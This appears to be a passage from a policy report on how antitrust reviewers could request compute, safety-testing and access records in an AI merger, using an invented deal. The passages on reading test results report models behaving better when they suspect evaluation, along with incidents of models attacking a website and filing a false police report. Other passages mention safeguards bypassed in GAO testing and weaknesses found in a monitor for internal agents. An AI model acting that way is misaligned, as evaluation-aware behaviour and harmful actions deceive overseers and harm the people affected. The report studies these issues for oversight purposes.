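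A US reviewer could not approve a deal on the ground that less competition would improve safety, however plausible that seemed. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence, reasoning that competition generally improves "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as price. That case concerned an agreement among rivals, but a court would probably reason the same way about a merger.

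### Where the law looks beyond competition

Some countries let a minister weigh other public interests, so safety can count for its own sake. The UK's list of public interest grounds does not include AI safety, but ministers have added to it quickly before. They added financial stability in 2008, while Lloyds was trying to buy the failing bank HBOS, and public health emergencies in 2020. If they added AI safety, the CMA would still assess competition, but the minister would make the final decision and might want all of the developer's test results.

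In Germany the economy minister can approve a merger that the competition authority has blocked, if the benefits to the economy or an overriding public interest justify it. The minister did so in 2019 for two makers of industrial bearings, Miba and Zollern, partly because of their value to the energy transition. Two merging AI developers could try a similar argument about safety, but they would have to support it with their own records.

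The EU Merger Regulation allows member states to act against a deal to protect public security, among other interests. South Africa's competition authorities must consider the public interest in every merger. The statutory list of public interests includes jobs and ownership by historically disadvantaged people, but not product safety.

### The companion chatbot order

The FTC has already compelled AI companies to answer detailed questions about safety, although not in a merger review. In September 2025 it voted 3-0 to use its 6(b) power to study companion chatbots, which act as a friend or adviser to the user. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC acted because media reports suggested that some companies had released companions without adequately checking the risks to children, according to its *Resolution Directing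 Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 requests and gives each company 45 days to reply under oath. Within 14 days, the company must say which requests it cannot fully answer and who holds the missing information. Most requests cover the period since January 2022. A few have no time limit, including one about research linking the product to harm, which also covers outside research the company has seen.

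Several of the questions would suit any AI developer with little change:

- How many employees work on trust and safety, AI ethics, or testing, and what are their titles?
- Which safeguards did the company consider or test before release, which did it adopt, and why did it reject the others?
- For each version, which measures and thresholds did the company use to decide whether it was ready, and who approved the release?
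- Which safeguards has it changed or removed since then, and why?
- What concerns have employees and contractors raised, and how did the company respond?

The question about rejected safeguards is especially useful because a company's published report usually describes only the measures it adopted. The FTC also asked about design choices that a company had made "in an effort to compete with other providers". A merger reviewer could ask which decisions about safeguards the company made for the same reason.

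The order is a limited precedent. The FTC was conducting a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so it did not have to connect its questions to a merger or to competition. The order shows that the agency thinks AI companies keep such records and can produce them in 45 days, but it does not establish that a court would find the same records relevant under the HSR Act.

In June 2026, nine months after the orders, the FTC's report was still forthcoming, according to Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. Ferguson told them the study would inform the agency's enforcement strategy and could help lawmakers writing rules for chatbots.

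On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, the outside evaluator.

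This too is a consumer protection matter, but it weakens the claim that the FTC has no legitimate reason to read safety records. It may also save work, because the companion chatbot order lets a company refer to answers it has already given the FTC, and merger staff could offer the same option to a target that had received one of these demands. The Justice Department would not have those answers on file if it were handling the merger.

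### What a developer keeps on file

The records below are the ones a reviewer is most likely to find at a company that trains its own models. Smaller developers may keep some of them only as messages and spreadsheets.

| Record | What it contains | What it may show about competition |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans | The dangers the developer meant to test for, and the score that would count as a failure | Which customers or rivals it had in mind; what it left untested |
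| Results before and after safeguards | What the model can do with its refusals removed, and what users can get from the released version | How much of the product's appeal depends on the safeguards |
| Outside testers' reports | Findings by evaluators, with the terms on which they worked | A check on the developer's own account |
| Incident logs | Failures in tests or in use, with dates and fixes | Reliability, and whether customers left afterwards |
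| Release decisions | Who approved, delayed or stopped a model, and why | How soon a rival product would reach the market |
| Safety staffing and chip-hours | The size of the team and its share of computing | What it costs to match the developer, and what a buyer might cut |

Developers and evaluators published examples of most of these in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators METR and SecureBio tested versions of models without the usual restrictions. Without such a test, a reviewer cannot tell a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one whose safeguards hide it. A model with a hidden ability is a riskier purchase, because safeguards can fail and a buyer with the weights can remove them.

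Incident logs have become a subject of dispute. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and in September that other models had unexpectedly interacted with government websites. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, Infobae reports. Ferguson said that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions and not acting on their own. Others might read the same logs differently, so a reviewer should ask for them as well as the company's summary.

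Release decisions can matter as much to competitors as to safety officials. OpenAI delayed its newest model in late September 2026 over safety concerns, according to Keith. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met safety standards. If the invented developer had held back a model in this way, a reviewer who looked only at its products on sale would underrate the developer.

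### A model request

FTC staff could have put the following wording in the Second Request of 3 May 2027. "Covered Model" would have the same definition as in the compute questions. "Safety Test" would mean any test of whether a Covered Model could cause or assist harm, or of whether its safeguards hold. Each request would cover the period since 1 January 2025 unless it says otherwise.

1. **Customers.** Submit all questionnaires, bids and reports on won or lost sales in which a customer raised safety, security or privacy. State the revenue from each of those customers.
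2. **Rivals.** Submit every comparison of a Covered Model's safeguards or Safety Test results with those of another company, including the other party to this deal.
3. **Tests.** For each Covered Model, list every Safety Test that the company planned, with the version tested, the dates, the number of attempts, the time and computing allowed, the pass mark and the result. Include tests that the company stopped or never ran, and explain why. Give results with and without safeguards where both exist.
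4. **Safeguards.** List the safeguards that the company considered for each Covered Model, and state why it rejected or later removed any of them.
5. **Outside testers.** Identify each outside tester. Submit its contract, its instructions, every draft of its report that the company holds, and any request by the company to delete or change a passage.
6. **Incidents.** For each serious failure of a Covered Model or its safeguards, state the date, the cause, the customers affected, whom the company told and when. Submit the logs.
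7. **Release decisions.** For each Covered Model, submit the documents on which the company relied to release, delay, restrict or withdraw it, including any objection by an employee.
8. **People and computing.** State, for each quarter, the number of employees who worked mainly on Safety Tests or safeguards, their budget and their chip-hours.
9. **Plans after closing.** Submit all plans and drafts concerning the other party's or the company's safety staff, testing standards, release rules and outside testers after the deal. State who will run the work, how many people will remain, what computing they will have and which tests will end.
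10. **Claimed benefits.** If the company contends that the deal will improve safety, state by how much, by when and at what cost, and explain why it could not achieve the same result without the deal.

The list begins with these two requests because they tie the rest to competition. If neither company can find a customer who ever asked about safety, staff would have little reason to insist on most of the others, unless the companies claim a benefit under the tenth request.

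Some of the records could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recently reported that its investigators had got past chatbots' safeguards, but it withheld their prompts and methods. The FTC could let the developer withhold similar details from its written answers, provided that an expert working for the agency can inspect the full records on the developer's premises.

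### How to read the answers

The developer certifies its answers on 10 September 2027. They cover the same tests of its main model as its public safety report, but the two differ in places:

| | Public safety report | Internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | "Our latest model" | A version saved on 6 October 2026; customers got a later one on 3 November |
| Time for testers to break the safeguards | Not stated | Four hours each |
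| Number of tests | 9 | 14 planned, 12 run |
| Hidden instructions that made the model leak customer data | 2% of attempts | 1 of 50 attempts |
| Harmful actions while working as an agent | 2% of runs | 20 of 1,000 runs |

Developers keep changing a model until release and often afterwards. In the hypothetical case, the model had four more weeks of reinforcement learning after the tests, which could have strengthened or weakened its safeguards. The reviewer should ask which tests the developer repeated on the version that customers bought.

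Outside tests can have the same problem. In October 2026 the watchdog Common Sense Media reported that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active, according to Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Test dates and a record of when each control took effect would settle such a dispute. The watchdog receives money from OpenAI, so a reviewer would also want to know who pays an outside tester, even when its findings are critical.

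**Time allowed for testing.** A test that finds no breach in four hours is weak evidence that a model can withstand a determined attacker, because the model may still fail on the second day. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators triggered safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, then got usable information about planning an attack from each of them in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

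Outside evaluators often work under tighter limits than their reports' titles suggest. When METR tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents in March 2026, it sent one person for three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues. That person found several previously unknown weaknesses. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had six days to study the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

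**The number of attempts.** GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among the four platforms. The invented developer's leak test has the same problem. Suppose the cloud company's model failed 4 of 50 attempts on the same test and the developer's failed 1 of 50, so that the cloud company's failure rate looks four times as high. If the two models were equally safe and there were five failures in all, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 36% of the time. If the results were 40 failures in 500 and 10 in 500, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A clean result also needs many attempts, since a model that passes 20 out of 20 could still fail about one time in seven.

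**Tests not run.** The developer planned 14 tests and ran 12. It may have dropped two because they duplicated others, or because they would have delayed the release. Its messages from October 2026 are more likely to show why than an explanation written a year later for the FTC.

A developer whose model had no outside testing has not necessarily broken its own rules. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them when they are "available and feasible". They add that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which reveals little about how a developer supervises the AI it uses internally.

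**Results left out.** The developer ran 12 tests and published nine. The three omissions could be harmless, since a developer has good reason not to publish details that would help an attacker, but they could also include the one result that would worry banks. Outside evaluators' reports can have gaps too, as METR's did after Anthropic made redactions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and say whether any deletion affects their conclusions. If an evaluator has said which deletions do, the reviewer knows which passages to demand first.

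Models sometimes write during a task that the situation looks like a test, and Kaplan has warned that Anthropic's models have become more aware of evaluation. A model that behaves well because the situation looks like a test may behave worse with customers.

Suppose the developer's logs show that its model did something harmful in 20 of 1,000 test runs, a failure rate of 2%. In 400 of the runs, the model wrote that it suspected a test, and it did nothing harmful in any of them. The failure rate in the other 600 was therefore 3.3%. The rate when the model doesn't suspect a test could be higher still, because a model can suspect one without writing so. Suspicion can also raise the failure rate, if a model treats the scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt.

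In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion that it was being tested, after which the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A reviewer should ask whether the target has done anything similar, and compare its test results with incidents in ordinary use.

**Plans for the safety team.** The cloud company's draft plan keeps 6 of the developer's 18 safety testers. The company already employs 150 of its own, so the cut might remove only duplicated work. The list of tests that would end is better evidence of the deal's effect on testing than the headcount. If the list includes the leak test the banks asked for, the reviewer has a document showing that a feature customers paid for would get worse after the deal.

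## Asking about access to models

When the hypothetical developer certifies its answers on 10 September 2027, the FTC has the chip contract it has wanted since March and all the developer's customer contracts. The customer contracts show who may use the developer's models, on what terms and for how long. FTC staff still have to predict whether the cloud company would keep supplying customers that compete with it. All facts about the two companies in this section are again invented.

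### Six kinds of access arrangement

Customers that pay for each use of a model, partners that have their own copy, and government laboratories that test the model before release all have access arrangements.

| Arrangement | Terms to look for | What a new owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Who holds a copy, of which version, and whether they may modify it | Refuse to supply later versions |
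| Exclusive or early access | Who gets a new model first, and how long others must wait | Give its own products the head start |
| Hosting | Which clouds may sell the model, what fee they keep, what they learn about its users | Withdraw the model from other clouds |
| Prices and limits | Price, requests allowed per minute, notice needed for a change | Charge rivals more, or slow them down |
| Open release | Which weights anyone may download, and under what licence | Stop releasing new ones |
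| Testing rights | Which government institutes and researchers may test, and whether they may publish | Let the agreements lapse |

A rival with its own copy of the weights has the best protection against a hostile new owner, because it can keep running the model after the owner stops supplying it, though this protection weakens as the model ages. Open release gives similar protection, since a buyer can end future releases but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

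One contract may combine several of these arrangements, and companies can rewrite it quickly. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's products and models, including the model weights, until 2032. Access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the models, stayed exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud, except for US national security customers. OpenAI gained the right to release some weights openly.

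Six months later the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive and OpenAI can sell through any cloud, although its products normally launch first on Azure, according to Microsoft. Microsoft had worried that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon would breach the earlier contract, according to press reporting in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. In February 2026, Amazon had already won the right to be the only outside cloud distributing OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports. A reviewer who read only the October contract would have misjudged which clouds could sell OpenAI's products.

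### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC has examined such terms in detail once before, in a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers, according to the FTC's technology staff. In January 2024 the agency used its 6(b) power to send orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company had 45 days to file a sworn report. The FTC's order contained five specifications, which asked for:

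1. All agreements behind the partnership, including term sheets and side letters, and every strategic reason for it.
2. The company's influence over its partner, including any say in the partner's product launches, prices, hiring and decisions about who gets access, as well as regular meetings and board seats.
3. All analyses written for senior management of how the partnership might affect competition, other companies or the company's own plans.
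4. Senior management's documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, limits on the partner's freedom to set prices or grant access, competition in cloud computing and generative AI, and the company's willingness to supply others.
5. Everything the company had given to any government, including foreign ones, in an inquiry into the same subjects.

The companies were still supplying information in September 2024, eight months after the orders. The FTC announced that its commissioners voted 5-0 in January 2025 to let staff publish their findings.

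The resulting report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes how the cloud companies got much of their investment back as sales, because the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. Public reports put Anthropic's commitments at $4 billion or more with Amazon and $3 billion or more with Google. One cloud company had said publicly that different teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several of the five companies saw the two as linked. According to another document, the investor risked little because it could resell or use any capacity its partner didn't pay for.

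These commitments have since grown much larger. Anthropic now owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, Sean reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). If Anthropic has spent less than the minimum with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

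The invented developer's chip contract has a similar clause, which requires it to pay the cloud company at least $500 million a year until 2029. If a rival cloud offered the same chips for $400 million a year, the developer would not save money by switching, because it would have to pay both companies, a total of $900 million a year. The cloud company will argue that the merger changes little because the developer already depends on it. That is a fair point about chips, but owning the developer would also let the cloud company decide whom the developer sells to, which the contract does not.

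Several partnerships in the study also gave the cloud companies access to the developers' models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to sell products that used them. At least one provided for the two companies to place employees in each other's teams. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

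The three cloud companies, which all make models of their own, also saw business information that competitors normally keep from each other. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what computing infrastructure AI would need. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the partner's cloud had it.

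Anthropic has since described the same problem from the developer's side, warning investors in October 2026 that the three clouds have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through the clouds made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year, up from 11% in 2023. Before making its offer in the invented deal, the cloud company may have known which of the developer's customers were worth winning.

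### What the study left out

None of the five specifications mentions safety testing or the amount of compute used in training, so a company could have answered the whole order without disclosing either test results or compute totals. The closest is the fourth, which includes a question about limits on the supply of cloud services.

The FTC also limited two of the specifications to documents prepared by or for senior management, so it would probably have missed an engineer's message about slowing down a customer. It sent no orders to customers, other cloud providers or other developers, though staff acknowledged that they would need information from such companies to judge the effect on competition.

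The report says it is not a formal legal or economic analysis and cautions that its findings might not apply to other partnerships. It combines or omits many details because the law protects trade secrets. It often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership, so readers cannot tell whose contract contains it.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted to publish the report but dissented from its fifth section, which lists areas to watch. These include whether a cloud company might limit computing power for developers other than its partner, how hard it is for a developer to change clouds, and how a cloud company might use what it learns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".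 Melissa Holyoak, another commissioner, joined the dissent. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, suggested that the agency might later study whether contracts between such companies restrict speech.

Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* argues that the FTC report's own caveats make it a weak basis for a lawsuit. That seems right, and Ferguson's objection would be serious if the FTC cited the report's fifth section as proof of harm. It matters much less when staff are choosing what to ask, because they need only a reason to suspect a problem. Ferguson himself wrote that the agency must make sure large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to blunt competition from them.

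### A model request

The order's first specification could go into a Second Request almost unchanged, and its questions about exclusivity and access need only small additions. In the wording below, a "Rival" is any company that competes with either party in AI models, cloud computing or products that use AI models. "Covered Model" has the same meaning as in the compute questions, and each request covers the period since 1 January 2025 unless otherwise stated.

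1. **Contracts.** Submit every agreement on access to a Covered Model or on the supply of computing power, whatever its date, with all term sheets, schedules, amendments and side letters. Do not redact prices or quantities.
2. **Customers by access terms.** List every customer that has paid more than $1 million in any year, and say which are Rivals. For each, state the models available to it, the date it received each one, its price and rate limits, the end date of its contract, and the notice the company must give to change any of these.
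3. **Copies.** Identify everyone outside the company who holds the weights of a Covered Model, the version they hold and what they may do with it.
4. **Refusals and throttling.** List every occasion on which the company refused, delayed, slowed or ended a customer's access. State who decided and why, and submit the documents written at the time. Submit records of each customer's rate limits, response times and failed requests.
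5. **Information about Rivals.** State what the company can see of Rivals' usage, prices and plans through hosting, supplying or investing in them. Name the teams with access, and submit any rules that limit how they use it.
6. **Switching.** Submit all documents on customers that moved to or from another developer's model, including how long the move took and what it cost.
7. **Plans after closing.** Submit all plans, drafts and financial models concerning Rivals' access, prices, hosting on other clouds and open release after the deal.
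8. **Outside testing.** Submit every agreement that lets a government body or outside researcher test a Covered Model. State whether it continues under a new owner, and identify any term that restricts publication of results.

The first request rules out redactions because even public contracts can omit important terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its plan to list its shares. They left out chip prices, the capacity targets behind Amazon's financing and the revenue targets behind Google's, because US securities rules let a company omit details that it treats as confidential and not material to investors.

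Records written at the time are especially important for the fourth request, because a supplier that is short of chips can look like one that is punishing a rival. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at a few days' notice. Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said the company was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers. Both reasons may have been true, and logs would help to separate them in a similar case. If the invented developer had slowed all its small customers in the same week, a shortage would be a likelier explanation than if it had slowed only those that compete with the cloud company.

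### Whether cutting rivals off would pay

Reviewers usually ask whether the merged company could cut its rivals off, whether that would be profitable, and whether customers would be worse off. They can answer the first question from the contracts. Three of the developer's ten largest customers sell businesses AI assistants that compete with the cloud company's own. Two of their contracts end on 31 December 2027, the day after the earliest closing date. The third lets the developer change rate limits on 30 days' notice.

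The second question takes some arithmetic. The three customers pay the developer $120 million a year, and serving them costs it $48 million, so it would lose $72 million a year in profit by cutting them off. An independent developer would get nothing in return. If it cut them off after the merger, some of the rivals' own customers would switch to the cloud company's assistant, and the group would earn the profit from them.

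Suppose the three rivals sell $900 million of assistants a year, and 40% of the cloud company's revenue from its own assistant is profit. Each 1% of the rivals' sales that moved to the cloud company would then bring in $9 million of revenue and $3.6 million of profit. The number of percentage points it needs to break even is:

$72 million ÷ $3.6 million = 20

Cutting off the three customers would therefore be profitable if more than 20% of their sales moved to the cloud company. That depends mostly on how easily the customers could find another model.

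| | Rivals can replace the model | Rivals cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the rivals lose | 10% | 50% |
| Part of those lost sales that the cloud company wins | 50% | 60% |
| Share of the rivals' sales that moves to it | 5% ($45 million) | 30% ($270 million) |
| Profit gained | $18 million | $108 million |
| Profit lost | $72 million | $72 million |
| Net result per year | Loss of $54 million | Gain of $36 million |

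The developer's records of customers who switched models are the best evidence for choosing between the columns. A long outage can also help, because it shows how many users left when they couldn't reach the model and where they went.

The result can change depending on whether the cloud company can rent the chips to other customers. Serving the three rivals costs the developer $48 million. It pays $40 million of that to the cloud company, and half of that payment is the cloud company's profit. If the cloud company could not rent those chips to anyone else, the merged group would lose a further $20 million by cutting the rivals off, and the break-even point would rise to about 26%. If other customers were waiting for chips, the break-even point would stay at 20%. Cutting off a rival therefore costs the merged group less when chips are scarce.

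Other customers may leave too. Scale AI lost Google's business after Meta bought a stake in it, and banks that saw the developer drop three customers might look for a supplier that couldn't drop them.

Partial restrictions on access cost the owner less than a full refusal. Suppose the merged company gave the three rivals each new model three months late, and they bought 10% less from it as a result. It would lose $7.2 million and break even if only 2% of their sales moved to it. A reviewer who tested only a complete cut-off might therefore clear a deal in which delays would be very profitable, so staff need each customer's release dates and response times as well as its price.

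The calculation depends on estimates that can be badly wrong. When Microsoft agreed to buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard for about $69 billion, the CMA provisionally found in February 2023 that Microsoft would profit from withholding the game *Call of Duty* from Sony's PlayStation. New data on players' purchases then showed that Microsoft would lose money under any plausible assumption, and the CMA dropped the concern in March. In the US, a federal judge let AT&T buy Time Warner in 2018 after rejecting a related calculation by the Justice Department, partly because he found little support for its estimate of how many subscribers rival distributors would lose.

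### How a promise of access becomes a condition

The CMA was still concerned about cloud gaming, in which players stream games from a data centre. Before the CMA and the European Commission decided, Microsoft had tried to address this concern by signing ten-year agreements with Nvidia and several smaller streaming services.

In May 2023 the European Commission accepted a broader version of that promise and made it a condition of clearance. For ten years, European players with a licence for any existing or future Activision PC or console game could stream it through any service they liked, and the services received a free licence to let them.

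The CMA rejected a similar offer in April 2023 because it did not suit services that sell subscriptions to many games, or that use operating systems other than Windows. The authority also did not want to supervise terms for a market that was still developing. Microsoft then proposed a different deal, in which another publisher, Ubisoft, bought the streaming rights outside Europe for all Activision games released over the following 15 years. The CMA cleared that version in October 2023.

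The CMA's objection to supervising a changing market would be stronger for AI models. A game can sell for years, but a rival with guaranteed access to the invented developer's 2027 model would soon need the next one. The wording of the Commission's condition is the better precedent because it covered products that did not yet exist.

Suppose the cloud company offers to supply the three rivals for five years. Reviewers should want at least four terms:

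- **Timing.** Rivals receive every new model on the day the cloud company's own assistant does.
- **Price.** Rivals pay no more than under the contracts in force on 1 March 2027, and get any reduction offered to the public. A promise to charge rivals the same as the cloud company's assistant would be weak, because the assistant's payments would stay inside the group. Doubling the price for both would hurt only the rivals.
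- **Speed.** Rivals get the same response times and the same priority when chips are short.
- **Information.** The team that sells the assistant cannot see rivals' usage or their plans.

In the EU, an independent **monitoring trustee** checks that a buyer keeps such promises. The buyer proposes and pays for the trustee, who needs the Commission's approval and reports to it in writing. The Commission tends to want a fast arbitration process, so that a customer with a complaint doesn't have to wait for officials to act. A buyer that breaks a condition can lose its clearance and be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the US, the FTC can settle a case with a consent order, appoint a monitor at the company's expense and require regular compliance reports. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties for each day of the violation.

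A trustee for the invented deal would need someone who can read server logs. The cloud company should have to report every three months:

- when each customer, including its own assistant team, received each new model;
- each rival's prices, rate limits, response times and failed requests, beside the assistant's;
- every request for access that it refused or delayed, with the reason;
- every complaint and how it ended;
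- every employee who moved between the model team and the assistant team.

The trustee should also be able to check the reported response times by sending its own test requests to the model from an account that the cloud company can't recognise.

### Outside testers after a change of owner

Governments and researchers usually have access to a developer's models only because the developer has agreed to provide it. In August 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

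The structure of a deal affects whether such an agreement keeps its value. If the cloud company bought the invented developer's shares, the agreement would normally continue, because the same legal company would still be a party to it, unless its terms let either side leave when the owner changed. The cloud company might then decline to renew it. In the licence-and-hire version, the agreement would stay with a developer that had only 60 employees and might never train another model. The 140 people building the next model would work for the cloud company, which had made no promises to the testers.

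Testers' access to models matters to a merger reviewer only if it affects competition. It could do so if the banks rely on outside test results to compare models before they buy. The terms for publishing results are also relevant, because some software licences forbid customers to publish performance comparisons. If the cloud company's licence forbade this and the developer's did not, buyers could lose a way of comparing suppliers even if every tester kept its access.

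The reviewer should therefore ask what access each tester has now. A tester that can use a version without safeguards, or read the model's reasoning, could lose most of the value of its work if the new owner offered only the public version. If outside test results influence purchases, the authority could ask the buyer to honour existing agreements and extend them to any model that the developer's former staff build. In the EU, the AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose models doesn't depend on a contract, so it would continue under either version of the deal.

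## Checking answers when the parties know more

On 1 October 2027 the invented cloud company certifies its answers, three weeks after the developer did. FTC staff now have compute figures, test records and contracts, but nearly all of them came from two companies that want the deal to close. Staff have to decide which answers to believe and which to spend their limited time checking. All facts about the two companies are again invented.

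### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that a seller who privately knows how good a product is and can prove it should do so, even if the proof is unflattering. Buyers who see no proof assume the seller is hiding something, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing.

The same reasoning can apply to a merger. Suppose a reviewer thinks a deal would harm customers by $0, $40 million, $80 million or $120 million a year, each equally likely. The companies know the true figure and hold a document that proves it. The reviewer will impose conditions that cost them as much as the harm it expects. If nobody discloses anything, it expects the average, $60 million, and companies with lower figures want to prove it:

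| Deals whose parties are still silent | Harm the reviewer expects from them | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $60 million | The $0 and $40 million deals |
| $80 million and $120 million | $100 million | The $80 million deal |
| $120 million | $120 million | Nobody |

By the last row the reviewer knows every figure, even though the parties to the most harmful deal never produced a document.

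The result changes if proof is expensive. Suppose producing the document costs $50 million in delay and in trade secrets that might leak. The companies with the harmless deal still disclose, because staying silent would cost them $60 million. The remaining deals then average $80 million in harm. Proving a harm of $40 million would cost those companies $90 million in all, which is more than the $80 million cost of silence, so they don't disclose and neither does anyone else. The reviewer then imposes the same conditions on three very different deals. An AI developer that would have to hand over training logs and test methods could be in this position.

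A company may also have nothing to disclose because it never measured the fact in question. Suppose half of all companies don't know their own figure, and the reviewer can't tell which half. Of every eight, four are silent because they don't know, and their average harm is $60 million. The companies with harms of $80 million and $120 million can hide among them. The reviewer then expects this from silence:

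(4 × $60 million + $80 million + $120 million) ÷ 6 ≈ $73 million

Both harmful deals are now treated too leniently. An AI developer can plausibly claim ignorance, since it may never have added up the compute used in its failed experiments or run the test a reviewer asks about.

The theory also assumes that the reviewer knows what to ask for. A reviewer who has never heard of an unreleased model can't be suspicious of a developer's silence about it. Even people who know that information is missing may not be suspicious enough. In laboratory versions of the game run by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players with bad news often withheld it, and the players on the other side were too trusting.

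US reviewers also face a legal limit. If the developer ignores a question in a voluntary letter, staff can reasonably treat that as a reason to send a Second Request, but they would struggle to persuade a judge to block the deal on the same ground.

In a 1993 model by David Besanko and Daniel Spulber, only the merging companies know how much money the merger will save. An authority that cares about everyone's welfare does better by committing to favour consumers over profits, because the stricter standard discourages companies from proposing mergers with small savings. Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston showed in 2013 that an authority that sees only the proposed merger, and not the alternatives the companies rejected, should hold larger mergers to a higher standard. In the invented deal, the cloud company might have bought a smaller developer with less harm to customers. The FTC's demand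 for documents on other possible deals helps it check for such alternatives.

### What happens when nobody has to tell

In 2001 Congress raised the minimum size for reporting a deal from about $15 million to $50 million, which let researchers see what companies do when they no longer have to notify. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, and within each group compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. A general boom in deals would increase both kinds of merger, but weaker antitrust review should mainly encourage competitors to merge.

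After more mergers were exempted from notification, notifications fell by 70% and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell by about 90%. Mergers between competitors rose by about 324 a year, according to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the change consolidated more than $50 billion of US output over ten years.

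*New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) argues that Wollmann's study does not show harm. The study's industry codes are far broader than real markets. In 52 of 80 old price-fixing cases, the code covered at least 100 times as much business as the cartel affected. The agencies also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 after it, too few to show whether enforcement had weakened. Wollmann accepted that the study did not weigh the harm against the savings from fewer filings.

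*How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's summary in Microeconomic Insights of a study of US kidney dialysis, covers about 4,000 clinics that changed hands between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of those purchases. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced a sale in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for purchases exempt from reporting, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that reporting every purchase would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million, not counting companies' filing costs.

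*Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among drug companies. Net prices rose by 60% on average after deals too small to report, and by a small and statistically insignificant amount after the rest. Research on hospitals, however, has found no difference in average price effects between reported and unreported mergers.

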